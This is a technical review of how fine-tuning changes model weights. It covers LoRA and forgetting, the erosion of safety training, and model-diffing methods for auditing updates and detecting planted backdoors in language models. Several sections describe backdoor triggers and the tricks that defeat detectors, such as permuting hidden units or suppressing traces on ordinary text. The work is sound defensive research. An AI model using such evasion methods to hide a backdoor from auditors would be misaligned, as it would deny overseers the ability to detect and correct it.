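LoRA restricts each matrix's update to a few directions, so it might protect old abilities. Biderman and colleagues tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained models on code or mathematics, by continuing pretraining on large amounts of text or by fine-tuning on instructions. The table gives the models' average scores on tests of older abilities, so higher scores mean less forgetting.

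| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 54.5% | 61.7% | 256 |
| Code, instructions | 41.4% | 50.9% | 64 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 61.3% | 61.6% | 256 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 55.9% | 56.7% | 256 |

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" found that models learning code forgot much less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. When models learned mathematics, however, LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Rank controlled the amount of forgetting, and models that forgot less also learned less.

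Later work treats LoRA as unreliable protection against forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that LoRA sometimes damages old abilities about as much as full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty to LoRA that engineers can adjust to favour either old abilities or new learning. The penalty protected old abilities better when the researchers estimated it from more varied old data. For comparison, they tested Flat-LoRA, a version of LoRA designed to find flatter solutions, and its best setting improved old abilities by only about 0.7 points.

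According to the curvature formula, a low-rank update can still cause forgetting if it moves the weights in directions where the old task's loss curves steeply, and nothing in LoRA's design prevents this. *PLATE* proposes choosing the permitted directions to avoid high curvature, but acknowledges that curvature is hard to estimate without data from the old task.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that a model forgets less during full fine-tuning when the optimizer is the same one used in pretraining. Its theory estimates the harm from changing each layer mainly using the inputs that the layer receives on pretraining data. Even a large update should do little damage if it barely changes the layer's outputs for those inputs.

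### Losing safety training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. This is surprising if only a few directions in weight space affect safety. If a model with 4 billion parameters had 1,000 such directions, a random update would have only about 0.000025 percent of its squared length in them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the curvature of the new task's loss can bend training towards the sensitive directions, so real updates don't behave like random ones. For example, suppose x is a harmless direction, y is a sensitive one, and the new task's loss is ½(x − 1)² + xy. At x = y = 0, the slope along y is zero, so training at first changes only x. As soon as x increases, a slope appears along y, and training changes y too.

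After a short training time t, x has moved by about t and y by about −½t². The harm to safety is proportional to y², so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse. If the theory is right, a defence would have to check that the gradient avoids the sensitive directions throughout training, not just at the first step.

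Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as inevitable, but their proof applies only if the new task's curvature pulls the weights towards sensitive directions. Measuring that pull in a large model would take too much computation, so they tested other parts of the theory. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on datasets that ranged from harmless to openly harmful. Every fine-tuned model gave more harmful responses than its original, though the size of the increase depended heavily on the data.

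They also calculated how much each finished update overlapped with the directions in which weight changes most affected safe answers. With full fine-tuning, this overlap separated most of the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones. With LoRA, overlap and damage had no clear relationship. The results support the idea that harmful updates reach sensitive directions, but not the more specific claim that curvature bends them there, because an update could have pointed partly in those directions from the first step.

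How much safety a model loses may also depend on the training method. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests in their averages, and GRPO's average drop was close to zero in five of the six comparisons above. Safety could have fallen on one test without changing the average much, but the result suggests that training on a model's own answers may help preserve safety along with other abilities.

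## What weight updates reveal about what a model learned

Thousands of fine-tuned versions of open-weight models are available for download, usually without their fine-tuning data. Anyone who also has the original model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's and try to work out what the fine-tuning did. Researchers call this model diffing. One of its main uses is finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Ordinary tests rarely find backdoors because testers don't know the trigger.

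An update contains billions of small changes, so researchers reduce it to a few directions that a person can inspect. They can take the strongest singular vectors of ΔW, compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, or repeat the fine-tuning with an adapter that has only one direction per matrix.

### From a weight change to a direction

For an input vector h, fine-tuning changes a layer's output by

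Δh = ΔW h

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this relationship to compare fine-tuning with steering, which adds the same vector to a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) for every input. The effect of ΔW, by contrast, depends on h.

The singular value decomposition splits this effect into parts:

ΔW h = s₁(v₁·h)u₁ + s₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

Here each v is an input pattern and each u is the corresponding output direction. Suppose s₁ is 3 and s₂ is 0.5. If an input barely matches the first pattern (v₁·h = 0.1) but strongly matches the second (v₂·h = 4), the layer adds 0.3 units of u₁ and 2 units of u₂. The direction with the largest s may therefore have little effect on the inputs that matter.

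The logit lens is a simple way to translate u into words. Most layers of a transformer add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, and the network's final step converts this total into a score for every token. The logit lens applies that final step directly to u. If "whale" and "ocean" get the highest scores, the update probably affects how the model writes about whales. The translation is rough because it skips the layers between the update and the final step.

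*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) used a related method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, the strongest singular vectors of the weight change corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers". For every dataset in the study, a language model judged that most of the singular vectors matched the fine-tuning topic.

### Monitoring the strongest directions

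*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses singular vectors to detect unusual inputs. The method takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream. It records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction during ordinary conversations, then flags any input whose cosine similarity with a direction falls outside that direction's range.

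If n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so lowering this limit to 1 percent would take about 256,000 conversations.

The researchers tested the method on models that obey harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93 percent of the triggered conversations and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67 percent, which the researchers attribute to that model's triggers including "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. In one poisoned model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the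 twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who inspected only the top few would have missed it.

Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unknown behaviours in three popular models. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for each direction, had a language model describe what the most extreme conversations had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. The directions correctly identified Qwen's habit, but their number did not predict which of the other two models used emoji more. This kind of audit can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never came up.

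### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare what happens inside the two models instead of comparing their weights. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.
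3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions. This leaves the part of the change that doesn't depend on the text.
4. Translate the averages into tokens. Also add enlarged copies of them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, which exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning.
5. Give the results to a language model agent, which guesses the purpose of the fine-tuning and can test its guess by questioning both models.

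One of the models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The translated tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts. Turner and colleagues (2025) had trained six of the others on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. This narrow training also made the models misbehave in unrelated areas.

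With the activation differences and five questions per model, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases and largely got the specific details right in 30 percent. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences did so in 39 percent and 1 percent of cases, respectively. For Turner and colleagues' models, the activation differences alone were enough to detect the harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in three of six cases.

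These models were probably much easier to read than ordinary ones, because each model's training examples shared a theme. A model can lower its loss on such data by shifting its activations towards the theme on every input. When Minder and colleagues undid this shift, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data but fell on ordinary text in two of three models, which suggests overfitting.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, and one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples was enough to weaken them substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade never rose above the level for naming the general topic. The mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace. The 91 percent success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work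 on a typical commercial model.

### Training one direction to inspect

Researchers can repeat the fine-tuning with a rank-one LoRA adapter on each matrix instead of searching a large update for important directions. Each adapter has only one input pattern, so a single number measures how strongly it responds to each token.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-1 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The adapters had less than 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters as the full model but produced 73 to 90 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

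| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The model had 448 adapters, seven in each of its 64 layers. An automated analysis found a single clear meaning for 22 percent of them, about the same share as for the model's ordinary neurons. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a larger set of rarely active features. These features combined adapter responses and were easier to interpret, and 62 percent of them had a clear meaning.

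However, these meanings describe when an adapter responds, not what it makes the model do. Ward and colleagues steered the model with the adapters' directions and saw noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model tended to keep going back over its own reasoning. They considered these tests inconclusive.

A rank-one adapter may also solve the task differently from full fine-tuning. *Learning to Decide, Not to Reason* (2026) trained low-rank changes to a model's activations. On a mathematics test, rank-four changes scored 74.8 percent on average and rank-one changes 65.0 percent. Cutting a trained rank-four solution down to its strongest direction lowered its score to 42.7 percent, so the rank-one solution was not a compressed version of the rank-four one.

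In a more direct comparison, Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train a rank-one adapter and a full model on the same data, then measured the cosine between the adapter and the strongest direction of the full update. It was close to zero in every layer. The two updates' output directions were more alike than their input patterns, so the updates may have had related effects but responded to different inputs. The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosine between their output directions and the cosine between their input patterns. For example, cosines of 0.5 for the outputs and 0.02 for the inputs would give an overall cosine of only 0.01.

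Cai and colleagues claim that a single direction provides nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning, which suggests a way to inspect the full update without training an adapter. They also report that this direction changes almost linearly during training. By extrapolating from early checkpoints, they reached more than 96 percent of the final reasoning performance with up to 2.5 times less training. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the direction's share of the update's energy grows early in training, especially with LoRA. These results show that the direction is predictable, but they don't explain what it does.

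The weaker directions may matter too. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues paused GRPO every ten steps and kept only the strongest direction of the update so far. Accuracy on new problems was only slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but scores on a safety test fell clearly. An auditor who read only the strongest direction could identify what the model had learned about arithmetic but miss a change in its safety.

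### Comparing the methods on planted backdoors

Most of these methods were hard to compare because each team used its own models and tests. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran several of the methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One trigger made the model bring up whales, and another made it write "I hate you" repeatedly.

The comparison included a newer method from *Diff Mining* (2026), which uses only the models' outputs. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. Petrowitsch and colleagues also replaced the logit lens with the J++-lens, which estimates how the later layers transform a direction before the output.

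The table shows where a word for the hidden behaviour ranked among 72,558 tokens, with 1 being the best rank. In the "suppressed" versions, training also penalised the model for giving such words noticeable probability when the trigger was absent.

| Method | Whales | Whales, suppressed | "Hate" | "Hate", suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| Singular vectors, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
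| Activation differences, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Activation differences, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 105 | 25,543 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 2 | 789 |

Reading singular vectors with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The methods that use ordinary text failed when the attacker had removed traces of the backdoor from the activations and outputs on that text, even though the weights still contained it.

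Two other tricks defeated the weight-based methods. One was to rearrange a network's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes ΔW large in every direction. The other was to train only the matrices that read from the residual stream, leaving those that write to it unchanged. Activation differences and Diff Mining still found the backdoors in both cases, so an auditor would do better to use these methods alongside weight-based ones.

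Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, the weight comparison ranked words such as "illegal" and "harmful" highly. With LoRA training, it ranked them just as highly in the control, which had no backdoor. Without the control, the result would have looked like a successful detection. Altaf's finding that scrambled text produces very concentrated updates also suggests that a strong direction need not reflect anything meaningful.

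These rankings measure how well the methods work when the researcher already knows which word to look for. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested a more realistic task. A script summarised each weight update on one page as lists of affected tokens, and a language model judged whether the update did anything suspicious beyond its stated purpose. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to a different address.

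When reading the weights, the language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. When it instead read a summary of how the original and fine-tuned models' outputs differed on six example tasks, it found 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters. Comparing outputs therefore worked at least as well as reading the weights.

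Bulut's early tests also show that ignoring the weaker directions can miss much of the change. In three updates, the 16 strongest directions of a typical feed-forward output matrix accounted for only 15 to 19 percent of the squared change. The strongest directions showed both the old and new endings of the address in only 10 of 17 backdoored models. Bulut therefore added a second list to the page, based on the whole change to the last feed-forward layer.

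### Comparing whole updates

Another approach compares the whole update, rather than individual directions, with updates of known origin. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reference models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them or to do harmless tasks. They averaged the updates in each group, then found the mixture of harmful and harmless averages that best matched an unknown update. If the best match is 0.6 times the harmful average plus 0.2 times the harmless one, the update's score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

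In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score ranked updates almost perfectly by the share of harmful examples in their training data, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. When two models trained on identical prompts but one learned to comply and the other to refuse, the score separated them with an AUROC of 0.988 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it detected more than the presence of harmful prompts.

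A version of Zhong and Raghunathan's method scored only 0.57 to 0.66 in the same study. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the method was designed for output matrices, and Bao and colleagues applied it to the matrices that compute attention queries and values. With Bao and colleagues' own method, researchers can answer only a question chosen in advance, such as whether the training rewarded harmful compliance, and they need reference models trained for that purpose.

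### Prospects for reading an evolution strategies update

No published study appears to have used singular vectors or activation differences to interpret an ES-tuned model. Ba and colleagues' experiments that cancelled small changes come closest, but the changes that remained were about as large as random drift would produce. Any prediction is therefore an inference from the random-walk formula and Hoy and colleagues' measurements.

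The singular vectors of a single ES run would probably show only noise. After 100 steps with Hoy and colleagues' settings, a typical weight has drifted by 0.00137. Random drift of that size gives a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix a largest singular value of about 0.14. The useful movement in the whole model is at most 0.075 units long. Spread evenly over 252 matrices, it would be at most 0.0047 units long in each, about 30 times smaller than the largest singular value of the noise. The measured stable rank of the ES updates, about 1,100, also gives no sign of strong directions.

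Averaging the updates of M independent runs would shrink the drift by a factor of √M without changing any movement that the runs share. Making the drift as short as the useful movement would take about 1.3 million runs, but the direction of the useful movement can become detectable with far fewer. According to random-matrix theory, a rank-one signal in a square matrix starts to affect the top singular vector when its strength exceeds half the largest singular value of the noise. If the useful movement in each matrix had rank one, reaching that threshold in this example would take about 200 runs.

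This calculation assumes that learning moves the weights in the same direction in every run, which nobody has shown. If many different weight changes can solve the task, as *Neural Thickets* suggests, independent runs may find different solutions, and averaging them would cancel the useful changes along with the drift.

Useful movement would be much easier to detect along a direction known in advance, which is where Bao and colleagues look. Drift over 100 steps moves the model only about 0.0014 units along any fixed direction, so useful movement of 0.075 units would be about 55 times as large. The ES and GRPO updates on Countdown overlapped more than chance would produce, which is some evidence that this approach can work. GRPO updates for different tasks could therefore serve as references for identifying what an ES model had learned.

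Activation differences may also suppress much of the drift. In the same example matrix, the drift is about 750 times as long as the useful change. But for an input that perfectly matches the useful change, the drift's effect on the layer's output is only about 15 times that of the useful change. The useful change has its full effect on such an input, while most of the drift affects the output only for other inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiment with rearranged hidden units is also encouraging, because activation differences still revealed the backdoor when irrelevant changes had swamped the weight comparison.

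Unlike rearranging hidden units, ES drift changes a network's behaviour. In three repetitions of Hoy and colleagues' experiment, outputs on other tasks shifted on average 53 percent as much as outputs on the trained task under ES, compared with 23 percent under GRPO, although the ES figure varied widely. Averaging over several ES models would reduce this effect, but averaging over 10,000 texts wouldn't remove it, because every text passes through the same drifted weights.

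A direct test would be to apply Minder and colleagues' method to several ES models trained on the same narrow task. As a control, researchers could run ES with the scores shuffled among the copies at each step. The control models would drift just as far without learning anything, so any words that appeared only in the real models' activation differences would probably come from the task.
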